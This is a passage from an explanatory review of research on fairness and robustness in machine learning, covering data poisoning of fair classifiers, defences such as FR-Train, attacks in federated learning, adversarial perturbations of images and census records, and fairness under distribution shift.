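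However, the 53-point and 26-point gaps come from different attacks. The attack that produced the 53-point gap gives heavy weight to the fairness gap, and Chang and colleagues don't report the unconstrained model's test gap under it. Under the older attack, which ignores fairness, the exactly fair model's gap was 27 points, almost the same as the unconstrained model's 26. The COMPAS results therefore show that poisoning can eliminate the benefit of the constraint, but not that the unconstrained model would be fairer if trained on the same poisoned data.

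The evidence from the Adult dataset is stronger on this point. The older sampling attack left the exactly fair model with a gap of 17 points and the unconstrained model with a gap of 6 points. With flipped labels, the gaps were 27 and 6 points.

Chang and colleagues also tried adding randomly chosen records with the wrong labels. On Adult, this raised the exactly fair model's gap from 3 points to 24, while the unconstrained model's gap rose only from 7 to 8. Group sizes may explain the damage to fairness. The smallest category in the clean training data is women with high incomes, with only about 400 records. Of the roughly 1,540 added records, about 420 would be women with low incomes mislabeled as high earners, which doubles that category. On COMPAS, the same procedure adds only about 34 false records to the 150 or so in the smallest category, and the exactly fair model's gap rose by just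 3 points.

### How far the design shaped the results

Chang and colleagues removed hard examples before their experiments. A logistic regression model classifies only about 67% of the original COMPAS records correctly, which would make the effect of an attack hard to see, so they kept the 60% of records that were easiest for another model. Accuracy rose to 94%. They kept 90% of the records in the Adult dataset.

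This cleaning probably made the fair models look more fragile than they would have been on the full data, for two reasons. First, the hard records went into the attacker's pool and made up 80% of it on COMPAS, so even an attacker limited to real records could pick many that were unlike anything in the clean training and test data. Second, the cleaning shrank the attacker's target, the smallest category, from about 17% of the COMPAS data to 7%, and the proofs show how much a model's vulnerability depends on group size.

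Hard records alone cause only a small part of the damage. When Chang and colleagues added randomly chosen hard records to COMPAS, the exactly fair model lost 3.7 points of accuracy, the model with a 1-point tolerance lost 5.3, and the unconstrained model lost none. When they chose the records carefully, the losses were about four times as large.

The attacker did not need to know the fairness constraint to reduce accuracy. The sampling attack that ignored fairness lowered the exactly fair COMPAS model's accuracy to 70.8%, while the fairness-aware version lowered it to 71.6%. Knowing the constraint mainly helped the attacker widen the fairness gap, to 53 points instead of 27.

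Finally, all of the models were linear. A linear model can't fit a few odd records without also changing its decisions about many others. A neural network might memorise the poisoned records while treating genuine applicants much as before, or it might satisfy the constraint on the training data by memorisation and be less fair on new data. These experiments don't show which would happen.

### Flipped labels and demographic parity

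Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested a cruder attack in *FR-Train*. Their attacker flips the labels of 10% of the training data, all in one group, and chooses the flips that should reduce accuracy most. They measure fairness as demographic parity, dividing the lower of the two groups' approval rates by the higher, so 1 means perfect parity.

They compared ordinary logistic regression with three fairness interventions. One adds a fairness penalty during training and another reweights the records. The third, adversarial debiasing, trains a second network to guess each person's group from the classifier's predictions, and trains the classifier to make that guess difficult. Accuracy before and after the attack was:

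| | Synthetic data | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 88.5% → 81.9% | 67.4% → 63.1% | 84.7% → 81.9% |
| Fairness penalty | 80.6% → 76.0% | 68.2% → 61.2% | 82.6% → 80.1% |
| Reweighting | 76.0% → 71.5% | 67.1% → 67.1% | 82.5% → 79.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.1% → 76.9% | 68.0% → 57.0% | 76.7% → 56.3% |

The interventions did not consistently make models more or less robust to poisoning, and the choice of intervention mattered more than whether one was used. On the synthetic data, the unconstrained model lost the most accuracy but was still the most accurate after the attack. On COMPAS, reweighting lost no accuracy and beat the unconstrained model, while the other two interventions lost more accuracy than the unconstrained model did. On Adult, the penalty and reweighting lost about as much as the unconstrained model, but adversarial debiasing lost 20 points.

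The fair models also stayed much fairer than the unconstrained one. Their ratios on poisoned Adult data were between 0.74 and 0.76, down from at least 0.82, while the unconstrained model's ratio fell from 0.33 to 0.19. But Roh and colleagues adjusted the fair methods' settings to get similar ratios on clean and poisoned data, so some of the apparent stability comes from this tuning. A bank that kept its original settings might see fairness drop more and accuracy drop less.

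These results are much milder than those of Chang and colleagues. That fits the proofs, in which demographic parity reduces accuracy far less than equalized odds does. But the two sets of experiments also differ in their attacks and data preparation, so the fairness measure may not fully explain the difference.

### Defences that aim for both properties

Roh and colleagues' own method, FR-Train, adds another network to adversarial debiasing. This network learns to distinguish the training records, paired with the classifier's predictions, from a small set of trusted records, paired with their correct labels. If poisoned data has distorted the classifier's predictions, they won't match the pattern in the trusted data, and the network can detect the difference. Training adjusts the classifier to remove that difference. The network's output also sets each training record's weight, so suspicious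 records count for less.

FR-Train recovered most of the performance lost to the attack. With poisoned training data, its accuracy was 81.4% on the synthetic set, 67.0% on COMPAS and 80.9% on Adult, with ratios above 0.82 on all three. Its average accuracy over ten repetitions was somewhat lower, at 80.5%, 65.3% and 79.6%. The COMPAS average was still higher than the 63.1% of the unconstrained model trained on poisoned data, and FR-Train's decisions were far fairer.

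FR-Train needs trusted data. Roh and colleagues used a trusted set equal to 10% of the training data for the synthetic experiment and 5% for the others. With only 0.1%, the extra network made the classifier worse until they reduced that network's influence. To show that a trusted set is affordable, they paid online workers 3 cents per answer to guess the labels of COMPAS and Adult records, and combined up to 11 answers for each record. The resulting labels were about as accurate as a logistic regression model's predictions, which meant that only about two thirds were correct on COMPAS. FR-Train still did nearly as well with these labels as with the true ones.

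Cleaning the data first and then applying a fairness method often failed. On the synthetic data, a robust training method followed by the fairness penalty gave an accuracy of 52.9%, compared with 76.0% for the penalty alone. A cleaning step that ignores groups can remove or downweight the records that the fairness method needs.

FR-Train was less effective against a stronger attacker. In *Towards Fair Classification Against Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) let the attacker invent records, including the person's group, as long as each record stays within a set distance of the average for its label. Their attack, F-Attack, repeatedly adds the record on which a *fair* model would have the greatest loss. The target was a linear classifier required to satisfy equal opportunity between women and men on the Adult data.

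The harm depended on which group the fake records claimed to belong to. The attacker added 15 fake records for every 100 genuine ones:

| | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.7% | 3.7 points |
| Fake women, no defence | 68.6% | 4.7 points |
| Fake women, FR-Train | 72.2% | 3.8 points |
| Fake women, new defence | 80.0% | 3.7 points |
| Fake men, no defence | 77.5% | 22.1 points |
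| Fake men, FR-Train | 76.4% | 7.1 points |
| Fake men, new defence | 79.5% | 5.3 points |

Fake women lowered the classifier's accuracy but left it fair, while fake men lowered accuracy less but made the classifier much less fair. A bank that monitored only accuracy or only fairness could miss a successful attack. Using fake women, F-Attack left the fair classifier with 68.6% accuracy, compared with 79.2% under an attack designed for ordinary classifiers, so taking the fairness constraint into account helped the attacker considerably. But the main experiments include no unconstrained classifier, so they don't show how much of the vulnerability comes from the fairness requirement.

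The new defence searches for poison separately within each combination of group and label. In each category, it finds the direction in which the records vary most, tries removing the most extreme 10% at either end, retrains the classifier on the remaining data, and checks its accuracy and fairness on trusted data. After trying every category, it keeps the removal that helped most and repeats the process. Searching by category helps because a fake record can look normal among all records with its label but unusual among those that also share its group.

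The defence reduces accuracy only slightly when there is no attack, from 81.7% to 81.1%. But it requires trusted data and, with two groups and two labels, retraining the classifier eight times per round. Its benefits were also smaller on COMPAS. With 15% contamination and fake members of one racial group, the defended classifier was fairer but less accurate, at 65.3% compared with 66.5% without the defence.

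Xu and colleagues proved that poisoned records tend to stand out in this search if they are far enough from the genuine records and the genuine records outnumber them within the category. In the COMPAS example above, an attacker could add 211 poisoned records to a category with about 150 genuine ones, so the proof would not apply to the category where Chang and colleagues' attack concentrates.

### When several organisations train one model

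In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a server, which averages the copies. A dishonest participant can send any model it chooses.

Such a participant might want the shared model to discriminate. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, had shown that poisoned records can widen the gaps of ordinary models trained in one place, but they didn't test models with fairness interventions. Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, developed a federated version of this kind of attack. Suppose the attacker is one of three equal participants, wants the final model to be x, and expects the other two to send roughly w each. It sends 3x − 2w, which makes the average roughly x.

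In an experiment with ten participants and US census data, one attacker widened the accuracy difference between the records it targeted and the rest by 53 points, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 81.6%. The attack also worked on larger neural networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it raised the difference by 85 points in a 50-layer network, but the drop in overall accuracy, to 18%, would be easy to notice.

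Two common defences greatly reduced these effects. Krum discards models that are far from their nearest neighbours, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. With either defence, the accuracy difference in the census experiment changed by less than 2 points under attack. In the photograph experiment it grew by about 6 points, but accuracy was only about 64%, compared with 92% without an attack.

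These defences can themselves make a model unfair, because an honest participant with unusual data also sends an unusual model. Rance and Svoboda demonstrated this with a tiny artificial task in which one of six participants held a type of example that the other five lacked. Both defences discarded the sixth participant's contribution even though nobody attacked, and the final model was 100% accurate on the other five participants' data but only 50% accurate on the sixth's. The side effect was much smaller on the census data, where Krum widened the accuracy difference between common and uncommon records by 0.5 points and the trimmed mean widened it by 2 points.

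Rance and Svoboda argue that no defence based only on spotting unusual models can avoid this problem completely. An honest participant with rare data and a dishonest one may send the same model, so the server must accept both or reject both. Rance and Svoboda also tried rejecting models that would make the shared model less fair. This stopped the attack on the photographs almost entirely. In another artificial task, however, it rejected an honest participant whose model would have reduced fairness at first but was needed for the shared model to become fair in the end.

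In an older paper, *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021) found a similar conflict when they tested a defence against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The defence made the attack much less successful but increased the model's bias, especially when participants held very different data.

All of this evidence is about how robustness methods affect fairness, which here means similar accuracy across parts of the data. Rance and Svoboda expect fairness methods to clash with robust ones because fair averaging gives unusual participants more weight and robust averaging gives them less, but they did not test any fair averaging method.

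### Fair averaging as a target

*Fairis*, a paper from August 2026, tests a method called FairFed, in which each participant reports its own fairness gap and the server gives less weight to participants whose gaps are far from the overall average. A dishonest participant can exploit this rule by reporting a gap close to the average. Its model remains biased, but the server detects nothing unusual and may increase its weight.

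This attack was weak in practice. In an experiment with three participants and German credit data, the attacker matched the average, but its weight rose only from 34.2% to 34.9%. The two honest participants reported gaps of zero, so the attacker had to give up nearly all of its own bias to match them. On Taiwanese credit data and on Adult, the attacker didn't match the average within the 16 rounds of training.

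A participant that simply made its model as biased as possible usually lost influence under FairFed:

| Attacker's share of the weight | German credit | Taiwanese credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging by data size | 39.5% | 21.0% | 30.3% |
| FairFed | 38.0% | 0% | 18.0% |
| Rule proposed in *Fairis* | 0.5% | 4.8% | 18.3% |

Here the fairness intervention made training more resistant to attack, because it penalises the bias that the attacker tries to add. The advantage may not extend to better-disguised attacks. According to *Fairis*, Kasyap and colleagues found in 2025 that FairFed failed to contain an attacker who kept accuracy high while increasing bias. On the Adult dataset, the demographic parity gap reached 44.2 points with FairFed but 4.9 with FairTrade, another fairness method, so vulnerability again depended on the intervention.

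The proposed rule doesn't use the average. It gives each participant a weight proportional to η − F, where F is the participant's equal opportunity gap and η is a number slightly above 1. With η = 1.01, an attacker with a gap of 85 points and two honest participants with gaps of 30 points would get weights of about 10%, 45% and 45%. A larger gap always lowers a participant's weight, but never to zero. The server also limits the size of every update so that the attacker can't compensate for a low weight by sending a very large update.

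On the Taiwanese data, the rule worked even when the attack was hard to notice. One attacker's accuracy was only about half a point lower than in an honest run, but the rule still cut its weight from 33% to 20%. On Adult, moderate attackers got slightly more than a third of the weight, because the honest participants' models were already so unfair that the attacker's looked fair in comparison.

Reducing an attacker's weight doesn't necessarily make the shared model fairer for everybody else. On the German data, the honest participants' average gap was 36.4 points with the new rule, 39.0 with ordinary averaging and 33.3 with FairFed. On Adult, the new rule gave honest participants no advantage. These experiments used small neural networks and only three repetitions, and the results varied widely, so small differences between the methods mean little.

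The rule also relies on participants to report their gaps honestly, and a dishonest one could claim to be fair. Even honest reports can mislead the server. Suppose one bank has 99 good payers from group A and one from group B, and another bank has the reverse. If the model approves every good payer at one bank and none at the other, each bank truthfully reports an equal opportunity gap of zero, but the gap for the two banks combined is 98 points.

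## Experiments that perturb the inputs

The proofs about small changes to inputs left open whether a fairness requirement puts more or fewer people near the cut-off in real data. In experiments on images, fair networks were somewhat easier to attack than unconstrained ones. In an experiment on census records, a fairness requirement made the models less accurate but didn't increase the damage from an attack.

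### Faces, clothes and animals

In 2022, Tran and colleagues tested their theory on three image datasets. UTKFace has more than 20,000 photographs of faces, and the network had to predict either ethnicity (five categories) or age (nine bands). CIFAR-10 has small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and Fashion-MNIST has pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. The networks ranged from a small one with six layers to two much larger ones, ResNet-50 and VGG-13.

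The fairness measure was accuracy parity. The main intervention added this penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σ over groups of |average loss in the group − average loss overall|

Tran and colleagues varied λ between 0 and 2. They also tried an intervention that raises each group's average loss to the power q + 1, which gives groups with larger losses more weight in training. A group with twice the loss of another gets twice the weight when q is 1 and four times the weight when q is 2.

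As λ rose, the differences between groups shrank, but the overall error rate and the boundary error both went up. For a VGG-13 network that predicted ethnicity, the boundary error was up to 9% larger with the fairness penalty than without it. This is a relative increase, so a boundary error of 20% would rise to 21.8% at most. In the bell-curve example, the boundary error rose by about a quarter. Both errors also rose on the other datasets and with the other intervention, so the fair networks were slightly more fragile as well as less accurate on unperturbed inputs.

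The CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST experiments treated the image classes as protected groups, and the face experiments appear to have used ethnicity and age in the same way. The results may not carry over to a bank's model, where the protected groups differ from the classes being predicted. In that case, accuracy parity can move the cut-off away from where cases are concentrated, as in the earlier example with two mixed groups.

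The theory also predicts that fairness brings inputs closer to the decision boundary. An input's distance from the boundary is hard to calculate for a large network, so Tran and colleagues instead measured the difference between the network's two highest class probabilities. If a network gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the difference is 50 points. In their experiments, this difference fell sharply as λ rose.

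But this measures confidence, and a network can become less confident without its boundary moving. Suppose a network with two classes gives one a probability of 95% and the other 5%, a difference of 90 points. Halving the raw scores behind the network's probabilities would reduce that difference to 63 points without changing any image's distance from the boundary. The boundary errors are better evidence because they come from actual attacks.

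When Tran and colleagues combined adversarial training with a fairness penalty on the ethnicity task, stronger adversarial training made the network more robust at every λ they tried, but errors on unperturbed inputs rose considerably.

Tran and colleagues also tested the ramp loss, which caps the loss for any one image at 1. Networks trained this way were both fairer and more robust than networks trained with the usual loss in "the vast majority of the cases". They show the improvements in charts but give no overall figure, so it's hard to say how much the cap reduced the conflict between fairness and robustness.

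### A fairness budget on census records

In a more informative comparison, Rivas and Frank trained logistic regression and a small neural network on the Adult data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Sex defined the groups but wasn't an input to the models. The attacker could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each (about four years for age), but couldn't change categories such as occupation. The attacker aimed to cause errors, not to widen the gap between men and women.

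Rivas and Frank trained each model in three ways: normally, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a budget for demographic parity. The budget is a limit on the squared difference between the groups' average scores:

(men's average score − women's average score)² ≤ τ

They calculated this difference on perturbed training records. After each pass through the data, they raised the weight on the constraint if the squared difference was above τ and lowered it if it was below. Their main example used τ = 0.015, which lets the average scores differ by about 12 points. Because τ limits differences in scores and not in decisions, the demographic parity gap in the decisions can be larger or smaller than 12 points.

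They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy among high earners and the accuracy among low earners. A model that predicts a low income for everybody gets 50%. The attack success rate is the share of correct predictions that the attack turns into errors, or in other words the boundary error divided by the ordinary accuracy. These are the averages over three runs, with attacks of size 0.3:

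| | Balanced accuracy, clean → attacked | Points lost | Demographic parity gap, clean → attacked (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, normal training | 76.5% → 64.1% | 12.3 | 18.9 → 23.9 | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial training | 74.0% → 71.9% | 2.1 | 18.5 → 19.2 | 2.4% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial training and budget | 69.1% → 67.3% | 1.8 | 9.1 → 9.2 | 1.9% |
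| Small network, normal training | 78.3% → 62.8% | 15.5 | 18.6 → 24.2 | 18.6% |
| Small network, adversarial training | 77.5% → 74.2% | 3.3 | 18.3 → 18.9 | 3.3% |
| Small network, adversarial training and budget | 74.3% → 71.1% | 3.2 | 10.0 → 9.6 | 3.0% |

The budget halved the demographic parity gap, and the gap stayed small under attack, but the budget also lowered accuracy. Under attack, logistic regression was 4.6 points less accurate with the budget than with adversarial training alone, and the network was 3.1 points less accurate. These differences were already there on clean data. The attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 1.8 points with the budget and 2.1 points without it, and that of the network by 3.2 and 3.3 points.

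The same thing happened at the other four budgets. As Rivas and Frank tightened τ from 0.025 to 0.005, the clean balanced accuracy of logistic regression fell from 72.7% to 61.1%, but the attack always lowered it by a further 1.8 to 2.1 points. The attack always lowered the network's accuracy by 3.0 to 3.4 points. In this experiment, stricter fairness reduced accuracy without making the models more vulnerable to the attack.

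A tight budget can still be a bad choice for someone who expects an attack. With τ = 0.005, logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 59.0% under attack, compared with 64.1% for the ordinary model with no defence.

Much of the lost accuracy may come from the fixed cut-off of 0.5. Given a random high earner and a random low earner, adversarially trained logistic regression gives the high earner the higher score 88.9% of the time, and 88.6% with the main budget, so it ranks people almost as well as before. But far fewer men scored above 0.5. A different cut-off might recover some of the balanced accuracy, though it would also change the gap between the groups.

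The experiment is limited to one dataset, with three runs per setting. The attack used in training was weak because it took ten steps of 0.01 standard deviations, so it could move a field by only 0.1, even though the nominal limit was 0.3. The attack used in testing could reach that limit but started from a single random point, and a more thorough search might find more errors.

The biggest gap is that Rivas and Frank, as they acknowledge, didn't train a fair model without adversarial training. Their results therefore show only the effect of adding a fairness requirement to a model that already has a defence. A bank whose model has no such defence can't tell from these results whether the requirement alone would make the model lose more or less than 12.3 points.

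### The equal opportunity gap changes sides

Halving the demographic parity gap also reversed the equal opportunity gap. On clean data, adversarially trained logistic regression correctly identified 57.6% of high-earning men and 40.2% of high-earning women, an equal opportunity gap of 17.3 points in favour of men. With the main budget, it identified 41.8% of the men and 44.8% of the women, a gap of 3.0 points in favour of women. For the network, the gap went from 8.7 points in favour of men to 8.7 points in favour of women.

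According to Rivas and Frank, such a reversal occurs exactly when the women's rate rises relative to the men's by more than the original gap. For logistic regression, the women's rate rose by 4.5 points and the men's fell by 15.8, a relative change of 20.3 points, which is more than the original gap of 17.3 points.

The reason is that far more men than women in the data are high earners (about 31% against 11%, as the published rates imply). If a model must predict a high income equally often for both groups, it has to miss a larger share of the high-earning men, wrongly flag more of the low-earning women, or both. This effect grows as the budget tightens. Under attack at τ = 0.005, the equal opportunity gap was about 20 points in favour of women for logistic regression and 22 points for the network.

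The point at which the gap reversed varied a lot between runs. With the main budget, one of the three logistic regression models still favoured men under attack, so the near-zero averages don't mean that any particular model satisfied equal opportunity.

The reversal was already present on clean data, so the attack didn't cause it. It is a conflict between two fairness measures, and a bank that tracked only demographic parity would count the model as a success on both fairness and robustness. Most of the improvement in demographic parity came from predicting high incomes for fewer men. In logistic regression, their rate fell by 8.4 points, while the women's rate rose by only 0.9.

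### Attacks on the fairness gap itself

The fairness gap in Rivas and Frank's experiment persisted under an attack aimed at accuracy. An attacker who wants the model to discriminate can do much more harm. In *To be Robust and to be Fair*, the 2023 version of Chai and colleagues' paper, a network predicted gender from photographs of celebrities. Its true positive rates for younger and older people differed by 3 percentage points on the original images and by 86 after small changes to them.

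The main experiments ran the attack on demographic parity described earlier against small neural networks on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records and the celebrity photographs. Chai and Wang, who wrote the 2023 version, compared an unconstrained network with three fairness interventions. One adjusted the training labels, another added a penalty for violating equalized odds, and the third changed the decisions after training. They then repeated all four setups with adversarial training against attacks on accuracy.

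Without adversarial training, the fairness gaps rose sharply under attack, and the fairness interventions didn't help. Adversarial training slowed the rise even though it targeted attacks on accuracy, and networks with both adversarial training and a fairness intervention kept the smallest gaps. A simple inequality explains why both parts are useful. If the gap is the difference between the groups' average scores, then

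gap under attack ≤ clean gap + average change in group A's scores + average change in group B's scores

A fairness intervention reduces the clean gap, which is the difference between the groups' average scores before an attack. Adversarial training reduces how far an attack can move those averages. Suppose a bank has a fair model with a clean gap of 2 points, and an attacker can move each group's average score by 30 points. If the averages move in opposite directions, the gap could reach 62 points. A less fair model with a clean gap of 19 points, whose averages can move by only 3 points, can't have a gap above 25 points.

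Chai and Wang also trained a network against attacks on demographic parity and found that it became more resistant to attacks on accuracy. This agrees with their theorem that the two kinds of stability support each other. The 2025 version by Chai and colleagues again reports that their combined method improved robustness to both kinds of attack. The benefit is hard to compare across datasets because the training perturbations ranged from 0.005 on COMPAS to 0.2 on Adult. Chai and Wang chose the largest that still let each network train properly.

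Their results also show that a small gap between groups under attack can reflect a failing model. If an attack on accuracy succeeds completely, the model misclassifies everyone. Its true positive rate is then 0% and its false positive rate 100% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds perfectly.

### Attacks on fair image search

Attackers can also target image search by uploading pictures. A search engine built on a vision-language model converts the query and every picture into lists of numbers, then returns the pictures whose numbers are most similar to the query's. Such systems can favour one group. In one study, the widely used model CLIP returned an average of 6.4 pictures of men in its top ten results for queries that didn't mention gender.

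Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, attacked several vision-language models, including versions of CLIP that other researchers had modified to reduce gender or racial bias. Their attacker knows everything about the search system and adds a limited number of manipulated pictures to its database. The pictures still suit the query but all show the same demographic group. A search for "female CEO of an industry" might return pictures of male CEOs.

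The attack created or amplified bias even in debiased models. Compressing the pictures as JPEGs, which removes some of the fine detail that the attacker adds, weakened the attack but didn't remove the disparities. These results show that debiasing doesn't protect a model against this kind of attack, but they don't show that it makes a model easier to attack.

*Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) comes closer to the stronger conclusion. It describes an attack on a search engine with a separate fairness step, which reorders the results so that underrepresented groups appear higher. To do this, the engine must estimate each pictured person's group. The attackers altered pictures so that the engine would assign people to the wrong group and promote their pictures. They needed no access to the ranking model or its training data. Like the ten fake loan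 records in the first section, the altered pictures do harm because the fairness intervention reacts to them.

### What adversarial training does to classes

Some of the best-known results concern the reverse question of how making models more robust affects their fairness. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021), Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly widens the differences in accuracy between image classes, both on clean images and under attack. Other researchers found the same pattern at about that time. According to *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), Benz and colleagues reported that accuracy under attack can differ by more than 30 points between classes. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022) reports that the difference grows as the perturbations used in training get larger.

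Researchers have since developed many ways to train networks whose robustness is more even across classes. Some give more weight to the classes that do badly, some adjust the strength of the training attack for each class, and others optimise directly for the weakest class. *Fairness is essential for robustness* (2025) instead identifies hard training examples and augments them. All of these methods include evenness across classes in the goal of robust training, so they belong to the small body of work aimed at both fairness and robustness.

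Shah and colleagues evaluated 22 robust networks from a public ranking, 17 of them trained on CIFAR-10. The networks were trained for general robustness, not with the methods that aim for evenness between classes. For each class, they calculated a score that sets a lower limit on how much an attacker must change a typical image. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and dogs in the other four, while cars had the highest in ten. The networks used quite different training methods, so this pattern probably comes from the images themselves. Cats and dogs look alike, while cars look like little else in the dataset.

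They conclude that more robust networks tend to be less fair, because the difference between the best and worst classes is larger. Their own data support a more favourable reading. These are averages for the five CIFAR-10 networks with the highest accuracy under attack in the public ranking and the five with the lowest:

| | Best class | Worst class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most robust networks | 0.587 | 0.243 | 0.344 |
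| Five least robust networks | 0.336 | 0.082 | 0.254 |

The difference between the best and worst classes' scores is larger in the more robust networks, but the worst class's score is three times as high as in the less robust ones. The worst class has 41% of the best class's score, compared with 24% in the less robust networks, so the classes are also more equal in relative terms. Somebody who cares about the weakest class would choose the more robust networks despite the larger difference. The scores depend partly on a network's confidence, so they aren't a perfect measure of robustness.

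### Classes are not demographic groups

These results compare accuracy across classes rather than demographic groups, so they aren't evidence that adversarial training discriminates against any group. In a loan model, the classes are good payers and defaulters, so equal accuracy across classes means that the model has the same error rate for both. In the bank's original table, the model wrongly rejects 80 of 480 good payers (16.7%) and wrongly approves 112 of 520 defaulters (21.5%), a difference of less than 5 points. Yet among good payers, the approval rates of groups A and B differ by 10 points. Equalizing accuracy across the classes could leave that difference unchanged or increase it.

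The evidence on demographic groups is thinner and less consistent. Rivas and Frank mention a 2021 experiment by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training increased a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds on the Adult data. In Rivas and Frank's own experiment, the effect depended on the measure. Adversarial training left the demographic parity gap on clean data almost unchanged and prevented most of its growth under attack. But it widened logistic regression's equal opportunity gap on clean data from 12.2 to 17.3 points. This happened because the share of high-earning women the model identified fell from 49.4% to 40.2%, while the share for high-earning men fell only from 61.6% to 57.6%. The network's gap widened by less than a point. Under attack, the equal opportunity gap was larger with adversarial training in all six pairs of runs.

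Attackers can also fool a model more easily about members of some groups than others. Nanda and colleagues called this robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness* (2021). A model can have equal error rates across groups on clean data and still leave one group much more exposed to attack.

The advantaged group can be the more exposed one. For Rivas and Frank's ordinary logistic regression model, the attack reversed 18.9% of the correct predictions about men but only 6.3% of those about women. This is probably because the model predicts a low income for over 90% of women, many of whom are too far below the cut-off for a small change to matter. Adversarial training lowered these figures to 3.3% for men and 0.7% for women. Adding the fairness budget changed them to 2.4% and 1.1%, making correct predictions slightly harder to reverse for men and slightly easier for women.

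### Why comparing models can mislead

*Fairness and Robustness in Machine Unlearning* (2025), which studies networks that have to forget part of their training data, appears to contradict Tran and colleagues. It links larger fairness gaps to greater vulnerability to attack, so one might expect that making a model fairer would also make it more robust.

Even if models with smaller gaps between groups tend to be more robust, it doesn't follow that a fairness intervention will make a model more robust, because models with large and small gaps usually differ in other ways too. A badly trained network may be both unfair and fragile, and a larger or cleaner dataset might fix both problems without any fairness intervention. A fairness penalty often reduces the gap by increasing errors in the group that was doing well, which can leave whatever made the network fragile unchanged.

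In Rivas and Frank's table of six models, adversarial training confounds the relationship between fairness and robustness. Four of the models have clean demographic parity gaps of more than 18 points and lose an average of 8.3 points of balanced accuracy under attack. The other two have gaps of about 10 points or less and lose an average of 2.5 points. The fairer models therefore look much more robust, but both had adversarial training, and two of the four less fair models didn't. Among the models with adversarial training, the fairness budget changed the accuracy loss by no more than 0.3 points.

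## Experiments with simulated shifts

Comparing models that differ in several ways at once can mislead. Simulation reduces this problem because researchers change one thing about the data and leave the rest alone. They can change the group proportions, for example, by training on data with 10% women and testing on data with 50%. They can change the inputs by compressing photographs, adding noise to numerical records, or training on an unrepresentative slice of the population. They can also change the link between group and label by resampling the data until the link weakens or reverses, as Makar and D'Amour did with sex and pneumonia.

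Researchers can use these tests to learn whether an intervention works against a particular shift and how its effect changes as the shift grows, but not how often such shifts happen or how large they usually are. The tests also suit the theory unusually well, because a researcher who resamples the groups deliberately keeps the data within each group the same.

### The wrong baseline

Suppose a bank's training data contain few applicants from group B, but half of the applicants in a new region belong to that group. A model trained without a fairness constraint will probably do badly there, because the bank trained it on a different mix of applicants. If a fairness constraint happens to give group B's records more weight, the constrained model may be more accurate in the new region. But the bank could have given those records more weight without any fairness requirement.

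Asiaee and Aryan make this precise by splitting the difference between the two models into three parts. All errors are errors in the new region:

fair model's error − unconstrained model's error = estimation gap + price of fairness + baseline term

- The estimation gap is the fair model's error minus that of the best possible fair model.
- The price of fairness is the best possible fair model's error minus that of the best possible model of any kind.
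- The baseline term is the best possible model's error minus the unconstrained model's.

The price of fairness is never negative, and the baseline term is never positive. Suppose the best possible model gets 15% of applicants wrong, the best fair model 17%, the bank's fair model 18% and its unconstrained model 19%. The three parts are then 1 point (18 − 17), 2 points (17 − 15) and −4 points (15 − 19). They sum to −1, so the bank's fair model looks 1 point better than its unconstrained one, even though requiring fairness raises the lowest achievable error rate by 2 points.

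A better comparison would use a model trained for the new region's mix of groups. The obvious method is to give each group a total weight equal to its share there. This works well with plenty of data, but with little data it makes the model depend on a few people. If 200 of 2,000 training records come from group B and the bank gives them half of the total weight, the results are about as noisy as if it had only 720 equally weighted records.

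Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend a compromise, which they call shrinkage. Group B's total weight should be

λ = (1 − γ) · (share in the new region) + γ · (share in the training data)

where γ is between 0 and 1. It should be larger when group B has few records, and also when one model suits both groups, since the mix then matters less. In practice, the bank can try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data.

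In a synthetic test with 2,000 records, the smaller group's share rose from 10% in training to 50% in testing. Giving that group a weight of about 30%, halfway between the two shares, worked best. The log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most, was 0.542 with this weight, 0.556 with full reweighting and 0.551 with no correction. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation across the 20 runs, which was about 0.04.

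They then resampled Adult (grouped by sex) and COMPAS (grouped by race) so that the smaller group had 30% of the training data and 50% of the test data. The accuracies on the test data were:

| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 82.9% | 66.1% |
| Full reweighting | 83.1% | 66.5% |
| Shrinkage | 83.1% | 66.6% |
| Demographic parity constraint | 78.8% | 62.3% |
| Full reweighting and constraint | 78.5% | 62.0% |
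| Shrinkage and constraint | 78.6% | 62.1% |

The constraint lowered accuracy by about 4 points whichever baseline is used. The choice of baseline mattered more on COMPAS when only 10% of the training data came from the smaller group. There, shrinkage raised accuracy from 65.2% to 66.8% with no fairness constraint. Maity and colleagues had reported a gain of 1.8 points on COMPAS from an equalized odds constraint, also when testing on equal groups. The two tests differ in other ways, but reweighting alone might have produced much of that gain.

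A fairness constraint appeared to improve accuracy in only one of Asiaee and Aryan's experiments. They trained on 1,000 Adult records, 5% of them from women, and again tested on equal groups. The model with a demographic parity constraint was 76.2% accurate, which was better than the unconstrained baseline (74.8%) but worse than the baseline with shrinkage (77.5%).

The decomposition predicts this pattern, and the argument about baselines is sound, but this experiment is a weak demonstration of it because the accuracies are oddly low. In another of their experiments, with just as many records and only 1% women, the unconstrained model reached 82.3%. High earners are a minority of both sexes in the Adult data, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 79% of the time on equal groups. All three models did worse than that.

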